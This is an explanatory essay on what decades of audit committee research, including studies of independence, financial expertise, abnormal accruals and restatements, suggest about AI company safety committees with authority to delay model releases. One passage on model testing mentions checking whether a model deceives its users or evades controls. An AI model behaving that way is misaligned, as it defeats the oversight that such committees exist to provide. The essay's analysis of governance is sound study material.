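# What audit committee research predicts about AI safety committees that can delay model releases

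## What audit committees do, and why they are compared with AI safety committees

An audit committee is a small group of company directors who oversee the company's financial reporting and its outside auditor. Almost every company listed on a US stock exchange has one, and accounting researchers have spent more than three decades studying what makes them work. More recently, some AI companies have set up a similar board committee, called a safety committee, to oversee the safety of their models. A few of these committees have release authority, the power to delay or stop the launch of a model. Safety committees are too few and too new for anyone to have studied them at length, and audit committees are the most similar bodies with a long research record.

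A company's shareholders elect its board of directors. Under state law the board manages the company's business and affairs, as Klein (2000) explains in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, but it delegates daily operations to a chief executive and other senior managers ("management") and supervises them. Most directors of a large company have careers elsewhere and meet several times a year. They can work as a full board or delegate tasks to standing committees that answer to it. The outside auditor is a separate accounting firm that examines the company's accounts and gives a public opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. The company pays the auditor, which causes much of the trouble that the rules below try to fix.

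### One year's accounts, from draft to publication

When a company's financial year ends in December, its finance staff close the books and draft the accounts in January. Much of the work is arithmetic, but some of it requires judgment, such as estimating how many customers will never pay or how long a factory will last, or deciding whether a sale agreed on December 30 belongs to the old year or the new one. Managers whose bonuses depend on the result have a reason to make the choices that increase their pay. Researchers use the term earnings management for accounting choices that make reported profit look different from underlying performance.

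The auditor's staff test the draft by checking transactions against contracts and bank records and questioning the estimates. They then list the corrections they want. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, the U.S. law that governs most of this process, requires the auditor to report to the audit committee on the critical accounting policies, the alternative treatments discussed with management, the consequences of each, and the one the auditor prefers. The committee also gets the important letters between the auditor and management, including any list of errors that management left uncorrected.

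The chief executive and the chief financial officer certify that, as far as they know, the accounts contain no material untrue statement. They must also tell the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's internal controls (the checks that keep its records accurate) and about any fraud by managers, even if it is minor.

The committee then reviews the accounts with management, discusses them with the auditor, and decides whether to recommend that the board include them in the annual report. The company files that report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets. The committee discloses whether it made the recommendation, above its members' printed names, in the proxy statement that shareholders receive before the annual meeting.

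That recommendation is a weaker statement than reformers had asked for. They wanted the committee to say it believed the accounts followed accounting standards in all material respects. When the SEC introduced the statement in its December 1999 rule, *Audit Committee Disclosure*, it chose the weaker wording because of worries about lawsuits. It also acknowledged that committee members would probably rely on what management and the auditor told them.

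### When the auditor and management disagree

Suppose the auditor thinks the December 30 sale belongs to the new year, and management refuses to change the draft accounts. Congress made the committee directly responsible for resolving such disagreements. Its members can side with the auditor and press management to make the change. They can side with management, but they cannot write the auditor's opinion, so the auditor may still object in public or resign. They can hire their own accounting expert at the company's expense. They can also decline to recommend the accounts, and the board must then either change them or file them against the committee's advice.

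The committee also hires the auditor, sets the fee and can dismiss the firm. *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the SEC rule that put this part of the Act into effect, explains that an auditor who sees management as the employer may lack the incentive to raise concerns.

Congress did not give the committee a separate power to block the filing. But a listed company needs an audit report in order to file, and the auditor answers to the committee. Most disputes don't reach the point of blocking a filing. Accounting standards leave room for honest differences, and Klein cites theoretical work by Rick Antle and Barry Nalebuff in which disputes end more often in negotiated accounts than in the auditor's dismissal. If that is right, committee members spend more time arbitrating than looking for fraud.

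### How the US rules took shape

The SEC has encouraged audit committees of independent directors since 1940, and the stock exchanges adopted their first requirements in the 1970s, largely at the SEC's urging. Those requirements stayed loose until 1999. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) required every member to be independent but let each company's board decide which relationships compromised independence, so even a former executive could qualify. Nasdaq required only a majority of independent members, and the American Stock Exchange only recommended having a committee. *Blue Ribbon Committee on Improving the Effectiveness of Corporate Audit Committees* (1999), a summary by the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about 125 of 860 companies had current or former insiders on their audit committees.

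In September 1998 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained of earnings reports that reflected managers' wishes more than the company's performance. In response, the NYSE and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which ran Nasdaq, sponsored an eleven-member panel called the Blue Ribbon Committee, which published ten recommendations in February 1999. It said that companies with a market value above $200 million should have an audit committee of at least three members, all of them independent and all able to read a balance sheet or to learn how within a reasonable time. At least one member should have a background in accounting or financial management. The panel did not count people as independent if they had worked for the company in the past five years, took any pay from it beyond director's fees and a standard pension, had significant business dealings with it, or were close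 relatives of a recent executive.

Some company lawyers disliked the plan. Lipton (1999), in *Recommendations of the Blue Ribbon Committee*, asked whether it confused the roles of the board, the committee, the managers and the auditor. He also asked whether other directors would start deferring to the financially literate ones, which is a fair worry about any committee that relies on one or two experts.

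The exchanges adopted a softer version that December. The SEC's *NYSE Rulemaking* (1999) reproduces the NYSE text, which cut the wait for former employees from five years to three. A director with business ties could still serve if the board judged that the ties did not interfere. The board could also make an exception for one director who was a recent employee or an executive's relative, as long as it told shareholders why. Klein points out that a three-member committee could therefore comply with only two independent members. Each board interpreted "financially literate" and "expertise" for itself. The NYSE gave the board and the committee joint "ultimate authority" over the auditor, and Exxon objected that only one body can have ultimate authority.

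Congress settled that point in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the audit committee itself directly responsible for the auditor. It also required the SEC to have the exchanges refuse to list companies that did not comply, after giving them a chance to fix the problem. Most listed US companies had to meet the new standards by October 2004.

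Under the Act, every member must be independent. A member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company apart from director's pay, and may not be an affiliate of the company, such as a controlling shareholder. The SEC extended the ban on fees to payments that reach a director indirectly, through a spouse or the director's own law firm or investment bank. It dropped the exception for special circumstances, but newly listed companies get up to a year to replace their last non-independent members. The SEC left it to the exchanges to regulate ordinary commercial dealings.

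Congress required less on expertise. A company must disclose whether its audit committee includes at least one financial expert and, if it doesn't, explain why. The federal rule does not require the company to have one, as FindLaw's *Should I Accept that Invitation to be an Audit Committee Financial Expert?* notes, though the exchanges kept their own expertise requirements.

The remaining provisions concern money and information. The committee must approve in advance nearly all the work the auditor does for the company, so that management cannot use lucrative side contracts to influence the firm. The company must pay the auditor and any advisers the committee hires, in amounts the committee determines. The SEC asked for comments on a spending cap but set none, and it also required the company to pay the committee's ordinary running costs. The committee must also set up a channel through which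 employees can report accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously because, according to the SEC, managers may have little incentive to report their own questionable practices and employees may fear reprisals.

Readers who want the texts themselves can find them here:

| Subject | Location |
|---|---|
| Independence, power over the auditor, complaints, advisers and funding | Section 301 of the Act (15 U.S.C. 78j-1(m)); SEC Rule 10A-3 |
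| Disclosure of a financial expert | Section 407 of the Act (15 U.S.C. 7265); Item 407(d)(5) of SEC Regulation S-K |
| What the auditor must tell the committee | Section 204 of the Act (15 U.S.C. 78j-1(k)) |
| The committee's yearly report to shareholders | Item 407(d)(3) of SEC Regulation S-K |
| NYSE rules | Listed Company Manual, Sections 303A.06 and 303A.07 (in 1999, Section 303.01) |
| Nasdaq rules | Rule 5605(c) (in 1999, Rule 4310(c)(26)(B)) |

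### Independence, expertise and information

Researchers who ask why some audit committees do better than others mostly look at three conditions, and the rules supplied much of their vocabulary.

An independent director is a board member who doesn't work for the company and has no family or significant business ties to it or its managers. Researchers usually judge independence from the biographies in proxy statements. They then record the share of committee members who are independent, or whether that share meets a threshold, such as a majority or 100%. These measures don't capture a director's friendships, or gratitude to the chief executive who suggested the appointment.

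Financial expertise means training or work experience in accounting or finance, but studies and rules define it differently, so two studies of "expertise" may cover quite different people. A narrow definition covers people who have prepared or audited accounts, such as certified accountants and chief financial officers. A broad one adds people who have supervised that work. The Blue Ribbon Committee counted former chief executives, and the SEC's final definition of a financial expert can include them too.

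Information access is the committee's ability to learn what it needs, including from sources that management does not control. For an audit committee, those sources are chiefly the outside auditor, the company's internal auditors (employees who check its records and controls) and the complaints channel. People may have a channel to the committee but not feel free to use it. The Blue Ribbon Committee wanted regular meetings with internal auditors partly because, in some companies, such conversations carried an air of "treason against management", a phrase quoted by Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering. Access also differs from the skill to use the information, and a review of the field on Encyclopedia.pub treats the two as separate advantages of a financial expert. Information access is the hardest of the three to study because outsiders can learn about a director's career from public filings but rarely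 see what that director was told.

### From model testing to launch

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. After a company trains one, its staff and sometimes outside testers check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users or evades controls. Engineers add safeguards and test again. A safety team compares the results with thresholds that the company has usually written itself, and senior managers decide whether to launch, often to a limited group of customers first. A board committee can review the thresholds before testing starts, ask for further tests as results come in, or hold the launch after seeing the safety team's findings. After a launch it can press for restrictions or withdrawal, but by then customers are using the model, and if the company has published the model's weights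 (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, is one committee with the authority to delay a release. How much such authority matters depends on whether it produces a credible delay, meaning one that management expects the committee to impose when the evidence calls for it and expects to have to obey.

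### The comparison and its main weakness

On both kinds of committee, part-time directors have to judge technical work by full-time managers, who know far more about it and usually want to publish on schedule. Most of the directors' evidence comes from those managers or their staff. Objecting is visible and can hurt the director who does it, while the harm from staying quiet may not show for years, or at all. If independence, expertise or access to information helps directors on audit committees resist pressure from managers, there is some reason to expect it to help directors on AI safety committees too.

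The main weakness of the comparison is that audit committees have outside support that safety committees lack. US companies prepare their accounts under shared standards, called generally accepted accounting principles, and a licensed firm checks the accounts against those standards and signs an opinion on them. Committee members who doubt a number can ask the auditor whether it complies. The standards leave room for argument, which is why the Blue Ribbon Committee wanted auditors to discuss the quality of a company's accounting as well as its acceptability. But model safety has no equally settled standard, and no licensed profession that must sign off before launch. Members of a safety committee may have to decide what counts as safe enough while also deciding whether a particular model qualifies.

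A safety committee with release authority has more formal power than an audit committee. It can stop a launch outright, whereas an audit committee has to work through the auditor and the board. So the audit research is probably a better guide to how directors get information, and whether they stand up to management, than to what happens when a committee blocks a release.

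## Comparisons between companies: independence and financial expertise

Most research on audit committees compares companies with one another. Researchers record who sits on each committee, find some measure of how trustworthy each company's accounts were, and check whether the two are correlated after controlling for size, debt and profitability. Outsiders can't see earnings management directly, so researchers either estimate it from the published figures or use cases where a company admitted its figures were wrong.

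### Estimating earnings management from published accounts

Profit rarely equals operating cash flow, and accountants call the difference "accruals". For example, a company that delivers goods in December and is paid in February counts the profit in December, and a company that buys a machine spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. Most accruals are legitimate, but they give managers the most room for judgment, since an estimate of unpaid bills is easier to change than a bank balance. Researchers therefore estimate what a company's accruals should have been, given its business, and treat the remainder, called "abnormal accruals", as suspect.

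The usual tool is a regression that Jennifer Jones introduced in 1991 to study companies that were asking the US government for protection from imports, and so had a reason to look poor. Klein uses it in this form:

$$\frac{ACC}{A} = \alpha\,\frac{1}{A} + \beta\,\frac{\Delta REV}{A} + \gamma\,\frac{PPE}{A} + \varepsilon$$

ACC is the year's total accruals, meaning profit before extraordinary items minus cash flow from operations. A is the company's total assets at the end of the previous year, and dividing by it puts large and small companies on the same scale. ΔREV is the change in sales. A growing company usually has more unpaid customer invoices and more stock, which raise profit relative to cash flow, so β should be positive. PPE is the original cost of the company's property, plant and equipment. Depreciation on these assets lowers profit without any cash leaving the company, so γ should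 be negative. The α term is a baseline and hardly matters for a large company. The company's abnormal accrual is ε, the part of its accruals that the other terms don't explain.

The researcher estimates α, β and γ from companies in the same industry and year. Klein required at least eight companies per industry, and her largest industry had 315. "Normal" therefore means typical of the industry that year. If a whole industry exaggerated its profits in the same way, the exaggeration would count as normal.

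Suppose a company starts the year with $1,000 million of assets. Its sales rise by $100 million, its property, plant and equipment cost $600 million, and it reports a profit of $70 million on operating cash flow of $100 million. With the average coefficients from Klein's draft (α = −0.01, β = 0.03, γ = −0.08), the calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|
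| Actual accruals | (70 − 100) ÷ 1,000 | −0.030 |
| Baseline | −0.01 × (1 ÷ 1,000) | about 0 |
| Effect of sales growth | 0.03 × (100 ÷ 1,000) | 0.003 |
| Effect of depreciation | −0.08 × (600 ÷ 1,000) | −0.048 |
| Expected accruals | 0 + 0.003 − 0.048 | −0.045 |
| Abnormal accruals | −0.030 − (−0.045) | 0.015 |

An abnormal accrual of 1.5% of assets is $15 million, so about a fifth of the reported profit is noncash income beyond what a similar company would normally record. Managers may have booked a sale early, or a large customer may have paid three weeks late, and the regression would estimate the same abnormal accrual in either case.

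The regression has a known flaw. When a manager books next year's sales early, this year's sales and accruals both rise, so the regression counts some of the extra accruals as the expected result of real growth. Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney proposed subtracting the rise in customers' unpaid bills from the rise in sales when calculating expected accruals. If unpaid bills at the invented company rose by $40 million, its abnormal accruals would go from $15 million to about $16 million. The correction barely changed Klein's results either.

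The larger problem is that the measure of abnormal accruals is noisy. Among the companies in Klein's draft, total accruals averaged 7% of assets in absolute size and never exceeded 41%. The abnormal part should be a portion of that, but it averaged 11% and in one case reached 563%. A figure that large comes from a regression that fits the company badly, not from anything its managers did. The median, 4%, is more believable. Klein also tried fitting the regression to each company's own history, got an average of −988 on the same scale, and sensibly relied on the industry version. She acknowledges that any study of this kind tests both whether companies manage their earnings and whether the regression can detect it.

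### Large US companies in the early 1990s

Klein applied the method to non-financial companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Her draft has 687 observations from annual meetings between July 1991 and June 1993. Earlier researchers had mostly studied known offenders or companies with an obvious reason to overstate profits, and she wanted to study ordinary companies. She used the absolute size of abnormal accruals because managers sometimes understate profits, for instance to lower the company's price before buying it themselves.

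Her definition of an independent director also excluded former employees, and she tested several definitions of an independent committee. After controlling for size, debt, past losses, growth prospects and swings in earnings, she found that companies whose committees had an independent majority had abnormal accruals about a third smaller than other companies did (a coefficient of −0.39 on a logarithmic scale, significant at the 5% level). She found no such relationship for fully independent committees (a coefficient of 0.04) or for the percentage of independent members.

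This was awkward for the stock exchanges, which had just adopted rules aimed at full independence. Klein tested a majority on the grounds that a majority can decide what the committee does. If so, replacing the last insider on a five-person committee changes little, because the other four could already outvote that person.

However, this finding relies on only about 90 observations of committees without an independent majority, since about 87% of the committees already had one. The result was weaker in a model without the controls, and it disappeared when Klein moved the dividing line to 40% or 60%. She takes this as a sign that a majority is the critical threshold, but it could also mean that the result depends on which side of the line a few committees happen to fall.

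Klein found her largest committee effect where an outside shareholder with at least 5% of the company's stock sat on the audit committee. Abnormal accruals at these companies were around 60% smaller. Only 1.7% of the observations, about a dozen, had such a member. But the effect shrank steadily as she lowered the required stake to 4%, 3% and then 2%, where it was no longer significant. This pattern makes the result somewhat more credible than a dozen cases would normally be, because shareholders with less money at stake have less reason to check the accounts. In the draft, Klein also found more earnings management where the chief executive sat on the board's compensation committee.

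Klein's revised version, published in 2002, reports less earnings management at companies with more independent audit committees and at companies with more independent boards. In the draft, the result for boards had disappeared once she added controls. The effects were still strongest where outside directors were a minority of the board or committee.

The published version also reports that reductions in board or committee independence came with large increases in abnormal accruals. This is better evidence than a comparison of companies at a single point in time, because a company's permanent traits, such as its industry, can't explain a change. But something else may have changed at the same time. For example, a company heading for financial trouble might lose its outside directors and adopt more aggressive accounting without the first causing the second.

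If the same pattern holds for safety committees, going from all insiders to an independent majority would matter much more than removing the last insider.

### Companies that had to correct their accounts

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published, so researchers can observe it without estimating anything. Agrawal and Chadha (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, describe a restatement of earnings as essentially a direct admission of past manipulation. That is slightly overstated, since some restatements correct honest mistakes, but investors do take them seriously. In the paper's sample, share prices fell by an average of 5.6% relative to the market in the three days around the announcement.

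They searched news databases for US companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 and found 303 cases, excluding technical changes such as those following a merger or a new accounting rule. They paired each restating company with a control company in the same industry that had the closest market value and had not restated in the previous two years. Dropping companies with missing data left 159 pairs. The correction lowered profit in 130 of the 159 restatements.

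Agrawal and Chadha considered three possible effects of independence. Under their "impaired monitoring" hypothesis, managers can pressure directors who depend on them, so companies with independent committees should restate less often. Independence might also have no effect, because audit committees at the time usually met only two or three times a year, and a few outsiders may be unable to find a problem in a large company in so little time. Under the "information flow" hypothesis, independence could do harm, because insiders on the committee can pass on facts that outsiders would otherwise never hear.

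Agrawal and Chadha were equally suspicious of expertise. An expert might catch errors that other members would miss, or might have too little time to catch any. The other members might also relax and rely on an expert who isn't really checking. They call this "complacence", and Lipton raised a similar worry about the Blue Ribbon Committee's plan.

Restating companies were much less likely than the controls to have an independent director with a background in accounting or finance. Such a director sat on the audit committee at 15% of restating companies and 33% of controls, and anywhere on the board at 18% and 44%. The definition covered certified accountants, chartered financial analysts and people who had run a company's finances, for example as treasurer or controller, but not chief executives who had only supervised such people.

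After controlling for size and profitability, Agrawal and Chadha report that having a financial expert on the audit committee lowered the probability of restating by 0.22. That figure applies to their sample, which they built so that half the companies had restated. Suppose that one of two otherwise similar companies restated, and that only one of the two has an expert on its committee. If experts made no difference, the company with the expert would be the one that restated half the time. The model puts it at about 28% of the time. Restatements are much rarer among ordinary companies, so the result does not imply that appointing an expert cuts an ordinary company's risk by 22 percentage points.

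The result remained after controlling for debt, growth and the chief executive's influence on the board, and it grew stronger when the less serious restatements were removed.

Agrawal and Chadha found no relation between audit committee independence and the probability of restating, but the test was weak because so few committees lacked independence. Independent directors made up about 94% of the average committee at both the restating companies and the controls, and the median committee was fully independent. The finding doesn't contradict Klein, whose effect came from committees that lacked even an independent majority. Agrawal and Chadha also found no relation between restating and the independence of the whole board. That result is more informative because independent directors held only about 69% of board seats at the restating companies and 68% at the controls.

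They also found that the company's own chief financial officer sat on the audit committee at about 10% of the control companies but only 2% of the restating ones, or roughly 16 companies against three. With only the basic controls, the effect looked large, and it fits the information flow hypothesis, because nobody knows more about the accounts. It lost significance at the 5% level once they added the other features of the committee. With so few cases, the result is weak evidence, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has since made it nearly impossible to check in the United States, because a finance chief is not independent and can't join the audit committee of a listed company. The question still matters for safety committees, because a rule that keeps out everyone who works for the company also keeps out the people who know the models best, and the committee then has to get their knowledge some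 other way.

Restatement studies can count only the misstatements that are discovered. Agrawal and Chadha assume that serious accounting problems eventually become public, so their control companies had none. If that is wrong, an expert could reduce restatements either by preventing errors or by helping to hide them. They think hiding is unlikely because an independent director has little to gain from a cover-up and could lose their reputation. This seems right, at least for deliberate concealment.

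A good committee may also increase the number of restatements. Pomeroy and Thornton (2008), in *Meta-analysis and the Accounting Literature*, point out that independent committees can make the accounts look worse by identifying the need for restatements. The corrections can even show up as abnormal accruals. Grading safety committees by the number of problems their companies disclose would run into the same difficulty, because a company that reports no problems may have had none or may not have looked for them.

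### What other comparisons found

Research on outright fraud usually starts from Mark Beasley's 1996 article on board composition in *The Accounting Review*. Beasley studied 75 companies that the SEC had accused of fraud and found that fraud was less common where outside directors made up more of the board. Having an audit committee made no significant difference to the likelihood of fraud, as Klein notes, and the committee's makeup did not differ between fraud and non-fraud companies, according to Agrawal and Chadha. The SEC has limited staff and probably favors high-profile cases, so the companies it pursues may not resemble the ones it leaves alone.

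In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (2004), Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters found fewer restatements at companies whose audit committees were independent, met often and included a financial expert. This was much closer to what regulators had hoped for. The restatements in their sample came from the 1990s, before the exchanges tightened their rules in December 1999. Committees probably varied more in independence then, which may be why Abbott, Parker and Peters found an effect where Agrawal and Chadha did not.

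Jean Bédard and two co-authors (2004) compared US companies that had unusually large abnormal accruals in 1996, positive or negative, with companies whose abnormal accruals were small. Expertise, signs of independence and a clear mandate setting out the committee's responsibilities were each associated with less aggressive earnings management. A clear mandate is easy to write, but companies that write one may also be careful in other ways.

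In *The Effect of Audit Committee Performance on Earnings Quality* (2006), Jerry Lin, June Li and Joon Yang found that companies with larger audit committees had fewer restatements. They found no link between restatements and the committees' independence, expertise, number of meetings or members' shareholdings.

*Corporate Boards, Audit Committees, and Earnings Management*, which compared the years before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, also found a largely negative result. None of its three measures of earnings management varied with the audit committee's composition or expertise. The committee's size, its activity and its members' length of service did matter, but considerably less after the Act than before. By contrast, *Audit committee independence and financial expertise and earnings management*, by Alkebsee, Tian and colleagues, found less earnings management between 2010 and 2017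 at listed companies in China whose audit committees were more independent.

These papers disagree enough that a reader who picked three at random could reach very different conclusions depending on which three they were. Differences in period, country and definitions explain some of the disagreement. Chance must explain some of it too, because many of the samples contain only a few hundred companies and the groups that matter within them are much smaller.

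### Pooled estimates

Roberta Romano's 2005 article *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* concluded that the studies then available did not support the Act's requirement that every audit committee member be independent. She found the evidence for financial expertise somewhat stronger. Malik (2014), in *Audit Committee Composition and Effectiveness*, judged the later literature much more favorably and found support for both independence and expertise. Malik's review drew almost entirely on eight leading journals and left out unpublished working papers. If journals prefer papers that report an effect, this selection would bias the review toward a favorable conclusion.

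Other researchers have combined the studies statistically. A meta-analysis converts each study's result into a common unit, usually a correlation, and averages the results with more weight on larger samples:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{\sum N_i r_i}{\sum N_i}$$

For each study, r is the correlation and N is the study's sample size. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and −1 means one falls at a constant rate as the other rises.

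Two meta-analyses, *Audit quality, corporate governance, and earnings management* (Lin and Hwang, 2010) and *Audit committee effectiveness, audit quality and earnings management* (Inaam and Khamoussi, 2016), found less earnings management where the audit committee was more independent, had more expertise, was larger or met more often. The second covered 58 studies. A third, *Audit committee financial expertise and earnings quality* (Bilal, Chen and Komal, 2018), examined only expertise, in 90 studies covering 165,529 company-years. It found better earnings quality at companies with financial experts on the committee, and the relationship was stronger for accounting experts than for other financial experts. The paper recommends a tighter legal definition of an expert and at least two experts per committee.

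*Internal and external corporate governance mechanisms and earnings management* (Zehri and Zgarni, 2020) extends the 58-study analysis to 75 studies and reports average correlations with abnormal accruals, which are small. A negative correlation means less earnings management.

| Feature | Number of studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee independence | 35 | −0.038 |
| Audit committee financial expertise | 31 | −0.023 |
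| Audit committee meetings | 22 | −0.031 |
| Audit committee size | 28 | 0.022 |
| Board independence | 24 | −0.051 |
| Audit by a large accounting firm | 40 | −0.141 |

Zehri and Zgarni's numbers need some caution. In one passage they give −0.026 for independence and −0.063 for expertise, reversing the order they give elsewhere, so we can't tell from their paper which of the two matters more. Their 95% confidence interval for independence (−0.036 to 0.025) also does not contain the estimate reported with it.

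These correlations are all tiny, however. If half of all companies had an independent audit committee and the correlation were −0.038, about 48% of those companies would fall in the half of the market with more earnings management, compared with about 52% of the others. Noise in the accruals measure pulls correlations towards zero, so the true relationship may be stronger, but nobody knows by how much.

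The largest number in the table is for the outside auditor. It doesn't prove that large auditors are more effective than good committees, because companies that choose a large accounting firm may well be more careful to begin with. But it should still concern anyone designing a safety committee, which has no equivalent firm to rely on.

Pomeroy and Thornton doubt that researchers should average these studies. They tried to do so for independence and concluded that they couldn't do it reliably, because researchers define the quality of financial reporting inconsistently and don't replicate each other's work. The choice of measure accounted for about half of the variation in results. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with weak or null results are less likely to be published, and of incentives that reward researchers for the wrong things. Averaging makes that problem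 worse, because a result produced by a shared bias then appears to have the support of many papers.

Their most useful finding is that committee independence was more strongly linked to the quality of the audit than to the quality of the accounts. Their indicators of audit quality included auditor resignations, while those for the accounts included accruals and restatements. The finding fits the committee's powers, since it influences the accounts mainly through the auditor.

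More recent work has not changed these conclusions much. *Audit committee characteristics and firm performance*, a meta-analysis of 39 studies published between 2012 and 2022, found that companies with more independent and more expert audit committees performed better. But good performance doesn't show that a company's accounts are honest. Successful companies also have less to hide and can recruit good directors more easily.

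### Companies choose their own directors

Companies choose who sits on their committees, and the ones that choose independent experts probably differ from the rest in other ways. This is the most serious problem with all these comparisons, and a bigger sample or a better measure of earnings management would not solve it.

An invented example shows how much such comparisons can mislead. Suppose there are 100 careful companies, of which 60 have an expert on the audit committee, and 100 careless ones, of which only 20 do. Suppose 5% of the careful companies and 15% of the careless ones restate their accounts, and that having an expert makes no difference to either rate. Of the 80 companies with an expert, 6 would restate, or 7.5%. Of the 120 without one, 14 would restate, or nearly 12%. A researcher who couldn't tell careful companies from careless ones would conclude that experts cut restatements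 by about a third.

*Economic determinants of audit committee independence* (Klein, 2002) provides direct evidence that committee independence varies systematically with company characteristics. Using data from 1991 to 1993, the same period as Klein's accruals study, it found that audit committees were more independent at companies with larger and more independent boards, and less independent at companies with strong growth opportunities or consecutive losses. Growth and losses can also produce unusual accruals, so a company could have both a less independent committee and large abnormal accruals even if no manager manipulated the accounts. Klein's accruals study reduces this problem by controlling for growth and losses, but none of these studies controls for whether the chief executive is honest.

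Agrawal and Chadha tried to address this objection. They reasoned that if better-run companies were simply more likely to appoint experts, companies with experts should also have been more profitable, and they were not. The check has some value, but profitability is a crude guide to how carefully a company keeps its books, because a company can look profitable by misstating its accounts, as Enron did.

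Selection can also hide a real benefit. A company that knows its accounts are in poor shape may recruit an accountant to the committee to fix them, and the expert is then associated with a problem that existed before they joined. Agrawal and Chadha reduced this risk by recording each committee before the restatement became public. For 109 of the 159 companies, their data described the committee as early as the first misstated year or the year before it, and the results were essentially the same.

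An investor deciding whose accounts to trust can use the correlation whatever its cause, since an expert on the committee may be a good sign even if the expert does nothing. Outsiders could use the membership of an AI company's safety committee in the same way, at least until companies learned to appoint impressive people for show. But a legislator who wants to require experts, or a company that wants its safety committee to make a difference, needs to know whether the members change what happens. The better evidence on that comes from rules that forced companies to change their committees.

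## Studies of rule changes, and the role of information

A rule that forces some companies but not others to change their boards creates what researchers call a natural experiment, which avoids much of the selection problem. A company that chooses to appoint independent directors may be unusually careful, but we can't infer that about a company that was required to appoint them.

In 2002, Congress required US companies to have fully independent audit committees. The following year, the NYSE and Nasdaq required most listed companies to have an independent majority on the whole board. Many companies already complied with both rules, so researchers can use them as a comparison group for companies that had to change.

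### The before-and-after method

Suppose average abnormal accruals, as a share of assets, looked like this before and after the rules (the numbers are invented):

| | 2000 | 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that had to change | 6.0% | 4.5% | −1.5 points |
| Companies already in compliance | 5.0% | 4.0% | −1.0 point |
| Difference | 1.0 point | 0.5 points | −0.5 points |

The rule probably doesn't explain the whole fall of 1.5 points in the first row, since abnormal accruals also fell by a point at companies that didn't have to do anything, perhaps because auditors everywhere became stricter after Enron. Subtracting one change from the other leaves 0.5 points as the estimated effect of the rule. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

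The subtraction removes every permanent difference between the two groups, including those nobody can measure. It also removes anything that affected both groups equally. It can't remove a difference in how the two groups were already changing. For example, if many companies in the first row were young technology firms recovering from the crash of 2000, their accounts might have improved faster even without the rule.

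Some researchers use instrumental variables to convert the effect of the rule into an effect of independence. Suppose that, at the companies that had to change, the share of independent directors rose by 20 percentage points more than at other companies, and the rule reduced abnormal accruals by 0.5 points. Each extra 10 points of independence would then have reduced abnormal accruals by 0.25 points. The conversion is reliable only if the forced change was large, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error.

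### Effects on company performance

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used the new rules to test whether the value of independent directors depends on how hard it is for an outsider to learn about the company. They found that adding outside directors improved performance at companies that were easy to learn about and worsened it at companies that were hard to learn about. The details below come from the July 2007 draft, so the published figures may differ somewhat.

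The draft covers about 1,000 companies from 2000 to 2005. A company counts as affected if its audit committee was not fully independent in 2000, which was true of 36%. Over the next five years, the independent share of the whole board rose by 11 percentage points more at the affected companies than at the others, or about one seat on a typical board of ten.

Duchin and colleagues used data on the financial analysts who forecast each company's profits to estimate how easily outsiders can learn about the company. They assumed that this is easier when many analysts follow the company, the analysts agree with one another, and their forecasts turn out to be accurate. They ranked companies on each of these and combined the ranks into an index.

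On average, adding independent directors had no clear effect on performance. The picture changed when they allowed the effect to vary with the index. These are the draft's estimates for a 10-point increase in the independent share of the board:

| Cost of information | Profit relative to assets | Tobin's Q (approximate) | Stock return over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +2.9 points | +19% | +88 points |
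| Medium | −0.5 points | −6% | +9 points |
| High | −3.9 points | −31% | −69 points |

Tobin's Q is a company's market value relative to the book value of its assets. All the estimates in the top and bottom rows are statistically significant. Duchin and colleagues also found the pattern when they used each analyst measure separately, and the results were significant in eight of nine tests.

The size of these effects is hard to believe. The average company in 2000 earned about 15% on its assets, and the table implies that one more independent director on a board of ten could change that return by three or four percentage points. The draft's estimates for a switch from an inside to an outside majority are even more extreme. At companies where information is hard to get, the draft estimates that the switch lowered the five-year stock return by about 305 percentage points. The affected companies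 in that group gained 52% on average, so the estimate implies that a typical company that switched would have more than quadrupled in value without the switch.

When Duchin and colleagues left out the instrumental-variables step, the effect on profit at companies where information was easy to get was only about a sixth as large. They take this as a sign that ordinary comparisons understate directors' effect. But the gap could also arise because the method divides by the size of the forced change. That change was only 11 percentage points, and dividing by it multiplies any unrelated difference between the two groups by about nine. The direction of the results therefore deserves more confidence than their size.

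Before the rules, companies seem to have considered how hard it was for outsiders to get information about them when choosing directors. In 1996 independent directors held 62% of board seats where information was easy to get and 55% where it was hard to get. By 2005 the gap had shrunk from seven points to two. We can't tell from this pattern whether the original boards served shareholders well. Companies that were hard to understand may have had good reasons to keep insiders on the board, and the rules may have overridden those reasons. But Duchin and colleagues show with a simple model that a chief executive who packs the board to avoid scrutiny would also appoint fewer outsiders when information is hard to get.

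Tosun, in *Changes in Corporate Governance*, found worse results for the average company. In US data from 1998 to 2009, profit relative to assets, sales relative to assets and sales growth all fell at companies forced to add independent directors, after controlling for companies that changed their boards voluntarily.

### Effects on earnings management

Earnings management is a closer test of an audit committee than company performance is. *Does increased board independence reduce earnings management?* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2015) used a sample of 1,587 companies from 2000 to 2005 to compare earnings management before and after the reforms at companies that lacked an independent majority and at companies that already had one. On average, the affected companies showed no significant improvement compared with the others. Earnings management did fall significantly at affected companies where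 information about the company was easy to acquire. Singapore Management University, where two of the three authors worked, announced the paper under the headline *Enhanced board independence reduces earnings management* (2014), which omits the condition about information.

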